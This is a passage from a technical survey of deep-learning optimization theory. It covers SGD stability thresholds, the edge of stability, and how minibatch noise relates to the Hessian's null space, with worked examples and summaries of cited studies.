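2/η ≥ vᵀHv + p · Varᵢ(vᵀHᵢv)/(vᵀHv),

where Varᵢ is the variance across examples. This is the one-dimensional condition along v, with V_h equal to p times the variance of the per-example curvature.

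### The three-parameter example

In the linear model with inputs a₁ = (1, 1, 0) and a₂ = (1, −1, 0), H = diag(1, 1, 0). Each example's Hessian has one non-zero eigenvalue, 2. With full batches, p = 0 and λmax(C†D) equals the largest eigenvalue of H, which is 1, so the threshold is η = 2.

When B = 1, p = 1. Take S = a₁a₁ᵀ. C leaves S unchanged because H acts as the identity on the range, while D maps it to ½(H₁SH₁ + H₂SH₂) = ½(4S + 0) = 2S. The largest eigenvalue of C†D is therefore 2, and the threshold is η = 1. A direct check gives the same threshold, since each draw multiplies the drawn example's error by 1 − 2η, which stays between −1 and 1 only up to η = 1. Both C and D map the matrix for θ₃ alone to zero, and the same would hold for any further unused parameters.

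In this example, checking one top eigenvector of H may not be enough to find the limit. The eigenvalue 1 occurs twice, so (1, 0, 0) and a₁ are both top eigenvectors. Along (1, 0, 0), both training examples have curvature 1, so there is no variance and the condition that takes less compute allows η up to 2. Along a₁, the curvatures are 2 and 0, which gives the correct limit of 1.

Per-example gradients in the range prevent θ⊥ from settling at a point. For learning rates below the threshold, Mulayoff and Michaeli give the limiting second-moment matrix

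vec(S⊥) → η(2C − ηD)† vec(Σ⊥),

where Σ⊥ is the range block of the gradient noise covariance at the minimum. To see the formula at work, add cθ₁ to the first loss and −cθ₁ to the second, which leaves the training loss unchanged. With B = 1, the expected squared distance in the range settles at

ηc²/(2(1 − η)).

For c = 1, the distance is 0.056 at η = 0.1, 0.5 at η = 0.5 and 4.5 at η = 0.9, and it diverges as η approaches 1. Far below the threshold, it is nearly proportional to η. Mulayoff and Michaeli derive the same dependence for the average excess loss, which explains why the training loss usually drops when practitioners lower the learning rate.

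### How batch size changes the limit

A larger batch never lowers the stability threshold. Mulayoff and Michaeli explain the effect of batch size with a simpler algorithm that, at each step, uses a single random example with probability p and the full training set otherwise. For a suitable p, this algorithm has exactly the same stability threshold as SGD with batch size B. When the training set is large, only about one step in B uses a single example, so they conclude that SGD with moderate batches is nearly as stable as gradient descent.

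That conclusion depends on how similar the examples are. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 examples has curvature 1 in its own direction and is flat in all the others. Every non-zero eigenvalue of H is then 0.001, and gradient descent is stable up to η = 2,000. An SGD batch that contains a given example has curvature 1/B in that example's direction, so the limit for SGD is 2B. With B = 32 this is 64, about 3 per cent of the limit for gradient descent. Getting within 10 per cent of gradient descent's limit would take a batch of 900. Mulayoff and Michaeli's bound on the necessary batch size grows with the variance of the per-example Hessians for the same reason.

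The batch size can also change which direction limits the learning rate. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and two directions. Every example has curvature 2 along the first, which allows a learning rate η of up to 1. Along the second, one example has curvature 10 and the rest have none, so the average curvature is 0.001, and the direction could count as flat under the cut-offs that Huang and colleagues use. But with batch size B = 1, each draw of the unusual example multiplies the displacement along this direction by 1 − 10η, which limits η to 0.2. For larger batches this limit is B/5, so from B = 5 upward the first direction sets the limit, and increasing the batch size further doesn't raise it.

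*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes the general form of this pattern. On a plot of η against η/B, the stable settings fill a rectangle with rounded corners, bounded by a critical η and a critical η/B. In the example, the direction that all training examples share sets the critical η at 1, and the direction in which only one has curvature sets the critical η/B at 0.2.

### Testing the threshold on trained networks

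Mulayoff and Michaeli tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units and 807,940 parameters in total. They trained each network with squared error on 1,024 images from four classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Fitting 1,024 images with four outputs imposes 4,096 equations, so at a perfect fit at least about 99.5 per cent of the directions are in the Hessian's null space.

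To make SGD end as close to the threshold as possible, all runs started from the same point, with initial weights 15 times the usual size, which makes nearby minima very sharp. The learning rate then rose gradually to its final value, forcing SGD away from minima that were too sharp for that rate. A run counted as converged once its loss had stayed below 10⁻⁶ for 200 epochs.

With batches of 32 or more, the sharpness of the final minimum was almost exactly 2/η, as with gradient descent. With smaller batches it fell well below 2/η. For B = 1 and B = 2, Mulayoff and Michaeli also computed a lower bound on λmax(C†D) by searching for the direction v that maximizes the right-hand side of the condition that is easier to compute. Over a wide range of learning rates, this bound matched 2/η, which places these runs at the predicted threshold.

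The experiment's starting point and schedule pushed SGD towards the threshold, so the result does not show that ordinary training ends there. At larger batch sizes, the bound differs from 2/η and no longer determines the exact threshold. Mulayoff and Michaeli suggest that several directions then contribute to the instability at once.

### Other stability conditions

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, had already shown that some minima that are stable for gradient descent are unstable for SGD with small batches. Their condition for stability was sufficient but implicit. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021), Ma and Ying found a necessary and sufficient condition, but it requires maximizing the growth produced by Q over all positive semi-definite matrices, which is a hard numerical problem in d²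 dimensions. Mulayoff and Michaeli reduced this problem to computing an eigenvalue.

Dexter and colleagues summarize the per-example Hessians in a single number, the coherence measure σ. It is the largest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix with entries ‖Hᵢ^½Hⱼ^½‖, divided by the largest eigenvalue of any Hᵢ. Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. For Hessians of rank one and equal size, σ is 1 if the examples curve perpendicular directions and n if they all curve the same one. (The paper gives √n for the second case, but the largest eigenvalue of an n × n matrix of ones is n.) They prove that SGD diverges if

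λmax(H) > 2/η or λmax(H) > (σ/η)/√(n/B − 1).

In the three-parameter example, σ = 1 and n/B − 1 = 1, so the second condition guarantees divergence above η = 1, which is the exact threshold. The condition can be looser in other cases. For 100 examples whose directions of unit curvature are mutually perpendicular, with B = 10, it guarantees divergence only above η = 33, although the true threshold is 20.

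Dexter and colleagues checked their conditions on artificial quadratic losses with 100 examples. They ran SGD for up to 1,000 steps and counted a setting as divergent if the parameters grew a thousandfold in at least three of five runs. SGD diverged in every setting where the theorem guarantees divergence. Nobody had yet measured σ in realistic networks, and they list this as an open task.

*The alignment property of SGD noise* gives a stability condition that depends on all the curvatures together. For squared loss, SGD is stable only if the Frobenius norm of H is at most √(B/μ₀)/η, where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, and μ₀ measures how strongly the noise concentrates in curved directions. Null directions contribute nothing to this norm.

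### Average growth and typical runs

Mean-square stability is a strict criterion, because a few runs with huge displacements can dominate the average. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) uses a weaker one, under which a point is stable if the probability of being more than any fixed distance away from it tends to zero. Stability then depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average of the logarithm of each step's growth factor. In one dimension without gradient noise, this is the average of log|1 − ηh|, and typical runs converge if it is negative.

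If h is 1 or 10 with equal probability, the mean curvature is 5.5. Gradient descent is then stable up to η = 0.36, and the mean-square limit is 0.22. A typical run converges if |1 − η| · |1 − 10η| is less than 1, which holds for η below 0.23. It also holds for η between 0.87 and 1.1, far above the limit for gradient descent. At η = 1, the first batch with h = 1 moves the parameter exactly to the minimum.

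Chemnitz and colleagues regard a negative Lyapunov exponent as the proper SGD counterpart of the gradient-descent condition on the range. The choice of criterion changes which minima count as stable. Under the mean-square criterion, every minimum that is stable for SGD is also stable for gradient descent at the same learning rate. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent map for Neural Networks* (2025) applies a Lyapunov criterion to a ReLU model with two parameters and finds a setting where no minimum is stable for both SGD and gradient descent.

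Experiments on real networks have so far supported the stricter criterion. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that, in extensive tests by two other groups, SGD did not converge far beyond the gradient-descent threshold. This is possibly because a typical run can take very large steps away from the minimum before it returns. In the example at η = 1, a batch with h = 10 multiplies the displacement by −9. In a network, such a step could take the parameters out of the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

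### What happens beyond the threshold

The linearized dynamics diverge once η exceeds the threshold, but a real network can instead move to a flatter part of the loss surface. For example, the two-parameter loss ½(xy − 1)² has sharpness of about 16 at the minimum (4, ¼), while gradient descent with η = 0.2 is stable only where the sharpness is below 10. Starting from (4, 0.26), the error xy − 1 is 0.04, and over the next seven steps it becomes −0.09, 0.20, −0.43, 0.95, −2.07, 4.11 and −5.77. The eighth step brings the parameters to about (0.64, 1.33), and they then converge to a minimum near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. Instability in the range has moved the parameters a long way along the curve of minimizers, which cannot happen in the linearized recursion.

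Large networks tend to stay near the threshold instead of jumping far below it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that sharpness rises during full-batch training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reaches about 2/η. It then hovers there, in a regime they called the edge of stability, while the loss keeps falling, though not at every step.

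Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the plateau in 2023 with a mechanism that they call self-stabilization. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, summarize it with two quantities. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and s the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To leading order,

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηs)xₜ,

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²),

where α is the rate at which ordinary gradient descent raises the sharpness and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. While x is small, the sharpness rises at rate α. Once s is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows. The loss contains the term ½λmax(θ)x², so a large x makes it worthwhile for gradient descent to reduce λmax itself. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness falls, x shrinks and the cycle can begin again.

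Over a cycle, x² averages about 2α/β and s averages about 0. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) writes the average effect as an extra drift of −(α/β)∇λmax, which cancels the progressive sharpening exactly. At the minimizers of the two-parameter loss, the gradient is zero, so α is 0 and nothing raises the sharpness again after the jump. The sharpness therefore does not hover in that example.

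### The edge of stability with minibatches

With SGD, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches. Two papers from 2026 give different reasons. Liao and colleagues add gradient noise to the equation for x, with variance σ_u² along the sharpest direction. The sharpness can only stay constant if the average of x² is still 2α/β. Noise now supplies part of that displacement, so the oscillation must shrink slightly at each step, which requires a negative s. Balancing the two effects gives a gap of

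ηβσ_u²/(4α)

between 2/η and the sharpness. The gap disappears for full batches, and smaller batches widen it because they have noisier gradients. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement with measured gaps in several kinds of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their proof assumes that only one eigenvalue is close to the threshold.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, instead derive equations for the mean and covariance of the parameters over many training runs. For full batches, the edge of stability is the point at which the sharpness and the variance along the sharpest direction both stop changing. For minibatches, the variance diverges when the sharpness reaches

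2/(η(1 + κ/B)) − ηq/(2B),

where κ is the variance of the per-example curvature divided by the squared sharpness, and q measures how per-example gradients vary together with the slope of the curvature. The first term is the one-dimensional mean-square condition with V_h = κλ²/B. The second comes from third derivatives of the loss, so linear stability analysis omits it. In the nonlinear network that Schmid and Murray tested, it changed the threshold by less than 1 per cent.

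In Liao and colleagues' account, the threshold stays at 2/η and additive noise holds the sharpness below it, whereas in Schmid and Murray's equations the varying curvature lowers the threshold itself. Gradient noise vanishes when the model fits the data perfectly, so only the second effect can explain why the sharpness in Mulayoff and Michaeli's small-batch runs ended well below 2/η with almost no loss. Earlier in training, both effects can operate. Schmid and Murray also argue that a theory of the sharpest direction alone is incomplete because minibatch noise spreads into many directions at once. Their tests cover networks with at most a few thousand parameters.

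*Edge of Stochastic Stability* proposes tracking batch sharpness, which is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. Batch sharpness settles near 2/η under SGD even when the sharpness of the full loss does not. Liao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their equations.

All these limits are for plain SGD. Momentum, which adds a fraction β_m of the previous update to each step, raises them for large batches and lowers them for small ones. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), the largest stable curvature is 2(1 + β_m)/η for large batches and about 2(1 − β_m)/η for small ones. With η = 0.01 and β_m = 0.9, these are 380 and about 20, compared with 200 for gradient descent without momentum.

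Adaptive methods depart further from the linear theory. RMSProp divides each parameter's step by a running average of its past gradient sizes, so its updates are nonlinear even when the loss is exactly quadratic, as *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) points out. The same paper cites evidence that local quadratic models are good at predicting the training results of a language model with millions of parameters. So for such a model, the optimizer may be a greater obstacle to a simple stability threshold than the shape of the loss.

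## Does SGD's noise reach the null space?

At a minimum where the model fits every training example, minibatch noise is zero in every direction. Label noise persists there, but only in the range of the Hessian. Where training errors remain, noise can enter the null space through the second derivatives of the model's outputs. Experiments on trained networks find that weights spread along flat directions, but most of these directions are only nearly null. They receive little noise, and the weights relax very slowly along them.

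### The covariance of a minibatch gradient

Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i's loss at the current parameters, and let sᵢ be 1 if the batch contains example i and 0 otherwise. The batch gradient is (1/B) Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ. Each sᵢ has mean B/n and variance (B/n)(1 − B/n). Two different indicators have covariance −(B/n)(1 − B/n)/(n − 1), because an example that is in the batch leaves less room for the others. Adding up all the terms gives the gradient noise covariance

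Σ = p · [(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ],  p = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)),

with the same batch-size factor p as in the random walk. Along a unit vector v, this means

vᵀΣv = p · Varᵢ(vᵀgᵢ).

Noise along v therefore comes only from differences between the examples' slopes along v. At a minimum these slopes average to zero, so the noise along v vanishes only if every slope is zero.

Σ has rank at most n − 1, since it is the covariance of n vectors. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II* lists this low rank as a typical feature of noise in machine learning. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with 410,880 weights and 50,000 training images, at least 360,881 directions receive no noise at any given point. The rank bound doesn't determine whether these include the null space of H, because Σ depends on first derivatives and H on second derivatives.

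### Why the noise can stay in the range

The chain rule connects the two. The gradient of example i is gᵢ = Jᵢᵀrᵢ, where Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the model's outputs and rᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to those outputs. For squared loss, rᵢ is the error fᵢ − tᵢ. Let Aᵢ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, and suppose that H equals its Gauss–Newton part,

H = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ.

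When the loss is strictly convex in the outputs, every Aᵢ is positive definite. As with squared loss earlier, a null vector v then changes no example's output to first order (Jᵢv = 0), and so

vᵀgᵢ = (Jᵢv)ᵀrᵢ = 0

for every example, however large its error. Every per-example gradient is perpendicular to the null space, and the noise lies entirely in the range.

Cross-entropy is not strictly convex, because adding the same number to all outputs of a classifier leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged, but the conclusion still holds. A null vector v can shift all the outputs of an example by a common amount c, which makes the slope vᵀgᵢ equal to c times the sum of the entries of rᵢ. Those entries are the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the slope is zero.

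Noise did reach the null space in the earlier three-parameter example, where one loss contained cθ₃ and the other −cθ₃. Those losses are linear in θ₃, so they are not strictly convex in everything the model outputs. A linear model trained only with squared loss cannot have such noise, even on noisy labels, because each example's gradient at the minimum is a multiple of its input vector, which is perpendicular to every null direction.

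### How training error lets noise in

When a nonlinear model still has errors, its Hessian has a second term besides the Gauss–Newton term, the average of Σ_c rᵢ,c ∇²fᵢ,c over the examples. If this second term is negative along v, it can cancel a positive Gauss–Newton term. The loss then has zero curvature along v even though the outputs change, and the losses on individual examples can have different slopes along v.

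One parameter x and two training examples are enough to show this. Let the outputs be x − x²/2 and x + x²/2, with targets −1 and 1. Under squared loss, the terms of the average almost all cancel and leave

L(x) = ½ + x⁴/8.

The minimum is at x = 0, where the loss has zero curvature, so the null space is the whole line. Each example's loss also has zero curvature there, because its Gauss–Newton part is 1 and its residual part is −1, so the minimum is regular. But the two examples have slopes of 1 and −1 at the minimum, so single-example SGD takes a random step of size η along the null space.

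SGD's noise in the null space fades quickly as the fit improves. Because the two parts of the Hessian cancel along a null direction v, the average of ‖Jᵢv‖² is at most proportional to the size of the errors. The noise along v also has the squared errors as a factor, so it shrinks at least as fast as the cube of the error size, while noise in the range generally shrinks as the square. If all errors halve, noise in the range falls about fourfold and the upper limit on noise in the null space falls eightfold.

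### Interpolation, label noise and imperfect fits

At an interpolating minimum, every gᵢ is zero and so is Σ. *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wang and Wu, 2023) cites several proofs that, with squared loss, the loss value bounds the size of the noise. SGD can therefore converge to such a minimum with a constant learning rate. With cross-entropy, the noise never reaches zero, because a classifier with finite weights never assigns probability 1 to the correct answers.

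Label noise avoids this collapse. Suppose that at every step we add a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance ε² to the target of each example in the batch. At a point of zero error under squared loss with one output, the gradient of example i is then a random multiple of Jᵢᵀ, and averaging over examples and batches gives

Σ = (ε²/B) · (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ = (ε²/B) H.

In this case Σ is exactly proportional to H, so the sharpest directions receive the most noise and the null space receives none. Theorists often study label noise for this reason, although ordinary training does not add it.

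At minima that do not fit the data perfectly, minibatch noise remains at a constant strength. For linear models it stays in the range, but for nonlinear models the residual term can carry it into the null space. An L2 penalty on the weights also prevents a perfect fit. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that, with such a penalty, the noise persists even at the global minimum and gains a rank-one component, so Σ is no longer proportional to H. This component arises because the average data gradient must balance the penalty's gradient, which makes ∇L∇Lᵀ non-zero for the data part of the loss. The penalty also adds curvature in every direction, so directions that would be flat at a perfect fit are only near-null.

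### Is the noise covariance proportional to the Hessian?

Many theories of SGD assume that Σ is proportional to H in ordinary minibatch training too. The usual argument applies to losses of the form ℓᵢ = −log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Differentiating twice gives

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − (1/n) Σᵢ (1/qᵢ) ∇²qᵢ.

At a minimum ∇L is zero, so the first term is Σ/p. If the second term is negligible, Σ = pH.

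*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) justifies this step with a classical result about the Fisher information matrix, the expected outer product of log-probability gradients. If the model's label probabilities match the true distribution, the average of (1/q)∇²q over labels equals the second derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* instead treats the second term as small because only that term can produce negative eigenvalues of H, and those are tiny near a minimum. But the term could be large without producing any negative eigenvalues if it adds only positive curvature.

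Near zero loss, the gradients gᵢ shrink to zero but H usually does not, so the second term has to supply nearly all of H. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) work this out for two simple models in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*. In overparameterized least squares, the first term is exactly zero at the solution and H is not. In binary logistic regression, an example whose correct label has predicted probability q contributes to H with weight q(1 − q) and to the first term with weight (1 − q)². The ratio of these weights is q/(1 − q), which is 99 when q = 0.99 and 9,999 when q = 0.9999. The Fisher argument fails here because it requires the model's probabilities to match the labels. With fixed training labels, this is possible only with infinite weights, as Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*.

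Li and colleagues also trained small ReLU networks on artificial data with ten classes, 10,000 times per setting. With correct labels, the first term vanished as training converged. With 15 per cent random labels, its largest eigenvalues stayed at least ten times smaller than those of H. Yet the ten leading eigenvectors of the two matrices spanned almost the same subspace throughout training, as they did on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The directions of strongest noise therefore closely match the sharpest directions, though the magnitudes differ.

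For squared loss, a common approximation is Σ ≈ 2L·G for single-example batches, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It follows if an example's squared error is unrelated to its output gradient. *The alignment property of SGD noise* acknowledges that the approximation cannot be true in general. For example, it fails for a linear model with inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) if only the first example has an error. All the noise then points along (1, 1, 0), but the approximation gives equal noise along both inputs.

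Wang and Wu therefore compare only the trace of ΣG, which measures how much the noise raises the loss in one step, with the value that the approximation gives. They take Σ to be the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, without the ∇L∇Lᵀ term. In the linear example both values are e², although the matrices differ. For Gaussian inputs and enough data, Wang and Wu prove that the ratio of the two values stays within constant limits for linear models and some two-layer networks, whatever the number of parameters. In these models, a theory that uses only the total effect of noise on the loss can therefore rely on the approximation, but one that follows individual directions needs stronger evidence.

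### The superlinear relation

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that Σ is strictly proportional to H. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but Σ by 100, so any constant of proportionality must depend on the scale of the loss.

They propose a different relation, based on how a layer responds when one example replaces another from the same class. The input to the layer changes slightly, from a to a + Δa. The weights W would give the same result for the old input if they changed by

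ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Swapping examples is therefore like a small move in weight space, which changes the gradient by roughly the example's Hessian hᵢ times that move. If the moves have no preferred direction, Σ is proportional to the average of hᵢ², whereas H is the average of hᵢ. When all hᵢ are also positive semi-definite, noise along an eigenvector of H grows at least in proportion to the curvature and at most in proportion to its square. If a power law fits the data, its exponent should therefore lie between 1 and 2.

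To test this, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 3, 6 or 10 classes and four runs per setting. In each network, they computed Σ and H for one layer of 2,500 or 2,560 weights and fitted the exponent over the 200 to 1,500 sharpest directions.

| Data and network | Exponent, squared error | Exponent, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
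| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

With squared error, the noise is nearly proportional to the curvature, although three fits give exponents slightly below the theoretical minimum of 1. With cross-entropy, the relation is steeper in every setting. At an exponent of 1.5, a direction with a hundredth of another's curvature receives a thousandth of its noise.

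Zhang and colleagues trace this difference to the largest eigenvalue of each example's Hessian, which dominates the rest. Under cross-entropy, examples with a large leading eigenvalue tend to have a leading eigenvector that lines up with the sharp directions of H. When they replaced these eigenvalues with their mean, the exponent for cross-entropy moved towards 1, but the results for squared error hardly changed. The reason the two losses differ in this way is still unknown. In a network with four hidden layers, the exponent also fell from layer to layer towards the output. Several layers taken together need not follow a single power law.

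These fits don't show whether SGD's noise reaches the null space, because they exclude the flattest directions, where numerical estimates of H are unreliable. The derivation also drops terms that contain the per-example gradients, on the assumption that the curvature terms are much larger. In an exactly flat direction at a regular minimum, the curvature terms are zero and only the dropped terms remain. This happens in the one-parameter example with L = ½ + x⁴/8.

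### Do sharper directions fluctuate more?

For small learning rates, the steady-state variance of the weights from the previous section is about ηV/(2λ) along an eigenvector with curvature λ and noise variance V. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, flatter directions would have larger variance, as in a physical system at constant temperature. If V = kλ for some constant k, the variance is ηk/2 in every curved direction. If V grows faster than λ, sharper directions have larger variance.

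In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020), a preprint of their 2021 journal article, Feng and Tu reported that weights vary more along sharper directions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST and recorded the 2,500 weights between those layers for ten epochs late in training. They used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which the weights varied most. For each direction they measured the variance and a flatness F, the width of the region in which the loss stays below e times its value at the solution. The variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴. F⁻² is proportional to the curvature, so the variance grows roughly as the square of the curvature. They call this the inverse variance–flatness relation.

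They attribute this to the weights not having settled. When the loss is small, the pull back towards the minimum is weak, so over a limited time the weights follow a random walk in each direction, at a speed that depends on the noise, which is weaker in flatter directions. Their simplified theory yields F⁻² instead of the observed F⁻⁴. Unlike the other directions, the first principal component drifted steadily, because motion along it amplified the differences between the outputs for right and wrong classes, which keeps lowering cross-entropy. That motion comes from the average gradient, so it is not evidence of noise in a flat direction.

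Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, object that the loss is the wrong energy function for SGD. They construct another whose curvature matrix is proportional to the inverse of the weight covariance. Flatter directions of this energy have larger variance by construction, so the construction restores the physical law without explaining the covariance. They did not find the F⁻⁴ relation in their simulations, but they inferred the curvature of the loss from the measured noise and variance using an equation that holds only in a steady state. If the weights were still spreading, as Feng and Tu suggest, those curvatures are unreliable.

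Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object to the use of principal components, which produce spurious patterns in records of limited length. They measured variance along eigenvectors of H instead. They also took into account that, as noted earlier, the noise from shuffled data cancels over each epoch if the weights barely change. With M batches per epoch, the noise at two steps that are h apart has correlation

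−(M − h)/(M(M − 1))  for 1 ≤ h ≤ M.

For M = 1,000, as in the experiment, the correlation between neighbouring steps is only −0.001. But a step's correlations with all past and future steps add up to −1, which exactly cancels its own variance.

Kühn and Rosenow conclude that the variance is the same in all directions above a certain curvature and proportional to λ below it. Without momentum, the crossover is of the order of 1/(ηM), where the time to relax to the minimum equals one epoch. Their derivation assumes that Σ is proportional to H and stays constant as the weights move. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, the predicted fluctuations of the loss over the 5,000 sharpest directions were 62 per cent smaller than if the variance were equal in all directions. With the changed method, variance is therefore still smaller in flatter directions below the crossover, but it is proportional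 to λ instead of λ². *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation between variance and flatness from first principles for linear networks.

### A thousand runs from one minimum

Ignashin and colleagues trained a 386-parameter network on MNIST, then refined it with full-batch gradient descent to get close to a minimum. The network is small enough to compute H exactly. Its largest eigenvalue was about 6, while most of the others were close to zero or slightly negative. To separate the two kinds of direction, they started 1,000 independent SGD runs from the refined point and measured the variance across runs along each eigenvector of H.

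The variance rose and then levelled off in sharp directions, but kept growing in nearly flat ones for as long as the runs lasted. Covariances between different eigenvectors were small, so each direction evolved almost independently. The variance grew very slowly in any single flat direction, but there were enough of these directions for the runs to move noticeably apart.

Their formula for the variance after t steps is

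Var(t) = ηk(λ + ε) · [1 − (1 − 2ηλ + η²E[h²])ᵗ] / (2λ − ηE[h²]),

where h is the curvature of a batch along the eigenvector. It is the solution of the one-dimensional recursion for E[x²] from the previous section, with gradient noise of variance k(λ + ε). The small constant ε keeps this variance positive where λ is zero or slightly negative. For sharp directions, the formula approaches ηk/2. For nearly flat ones, it gives η²kt(λ + ε), which grows in proportion to time.

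The derivation assumes a quadratic loss, independently drawn batches, and ηλ below 1 in every direction. It also assumes that the entries of the batch Hessian, written in the eigenvector basis, fluctuate independently and mostly on the diagonal. That noise is nearly proportional to curvature is taken from observation, and Ignashin and colleagues offer one mechanism for it. If each example's loss depends on the parameters only through their product with a random vector b, then its gradient is a multiple of b and its Hessian is a multiple of bbᵀ, so the same vectors determine both. Because the theory does not predict the constant k, the small experiments mainly test how the variance differs between directions, and the measured and predicted profiles agreed well.

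The pattern also appeared in a language model with 960 parameters, trained on the works of Shakespeare to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue of its loss Hessian was about 217, but again most were close to zero.

For a larger test, Ignashin and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.6 million parameters on WikiText-2. They ran 50 copies from one checkpoint and followed the 20 sharpest directions at learning rates η of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. The variance levelled off at a value roughly proportional to η. With k estimated at the smallest learning rate, the full formula predicted the variance at the other two with a median error below 10 per cent. The simpler formula ηk/2 was off by up to 25 per cent at the largest learning rate.

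The variance also hardly depended on λ in these directions, but that is a weak test because their curvatures ranged only from 46.5 to 55.8. The Hessian at the checkpoint still had negative eigenvalues, so the checkpoint was not a true minimum. The researchers also could not measure diffusion in flat directions at this scale.

### Near-null directions and the length of the run

Most of these findings fit together once exactly null directions are kept apart from near-null ones. A direction with curvature λ relaxes in about 1/(ηλ) steps. If the noise variance is kλ and batches are independent, the variance after t steps is, to leading order in η,

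Var(t) ≈ (ηk/2)(1 − e^(−2ηλt)).

A run much longer than 1/(ηλ) steps reaches the plateau, and a much shorter one ends while the growth is still linear. The numbers below are for η = 0.1.

| Curvature λ | Relaxation time (steps) | Share of plateau after 10,000 steps | Share after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 2% | 86% |
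| 0 | never relaxes | 0% | 0% |

After 10,000 steps, the variance is larger in sharper directions, even though it eventually plateaus at the same value in all curved directions. Ignashin and colleagues attribute the inverse variance–flatness relation to stopping before the variance in the flat directions has plateaued. By the same formula, a direction with small positive curvature has a stationary variance, but a run of ordinary length does not reach it.

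When SGD samples data without replacement, near-null directions stop spreading after roughly one epoch, well before they reach the plateau. Ignashin and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment this way, and the variance across runs fell sharply, as Kühn and Rosenow's calculation implies. If Feng and Tu used all 60,000 MNIST images, their batches of 50 made 1,200 steps per epoch. At their learning rate of 0.1, any direction with curvature well below 1/(0.1 × 1,200) ≈ 0.008 would have had reduced variance. This accounts for the sign of the relation they found. Its steepness may come partly from the use of principal components and partly from noise that grows faster than curvature under cross-entropy.

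The bottom row of the table describes exactly null directions under noise proportional to H. To this order of approximation, SGD does not move the parameters along these directions, however long training runs. The diffusion that Ignashin and colleagues measured is consistent with this because their flat directions had small non-zero eigenvalues, some of them negative. Negative curvature near a minimum comes from the residual term, which can also add noise in the null space, so their formula needs the constant ε at the flat end of the spectrum. When ε is above zero, the parameters diffuse even along a direction with λ = 0, at a rate of η²kε per step. Under squared loss, ε falls to zero as the model approaches a perfect fit.

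## Does the null space coincide with the set of equally good solutions?

The null space does not always coincide with the set of equally good solutions. Every direction in which a set of minimizers extends lies in the null space, but the null space can also contain directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. For overparameterized models with smooth activation functions, the two coincide at every zero-error solution for almost all training data. The exceptions include sparse solutions, which training may favour. In trained networks, the Hessian eigenvalues approach zero without a gap, so the size of the null space depends on the chosen cut-off.

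### When the two coincide

As with the continuous symmetries described earlier, any smooth curve of minimizers through θ* has its tangent at θ* in the null space. Zero curvature along a direction is therefore necessary for the loss to stay at its minimum, but not sufficient, because higher-order terms can still raise the loss.

Let Γ be the set of minimizers near θ* with loss L*. The Morse–Bott property holds at θ* if Γ is a smooth manifold there and its tangent space, the set of directions in which it extends, equals the null space of H. Optimization theorists more often work with three inequalities, which need to hold only near θ* and for some constant μ > 0.

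| Condition | Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) | ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ) − L*) | A high loss comes with a steep slope |
| Error bound | ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ μ · dist(θ, Γ) | The slope grows with the distance from Γ |
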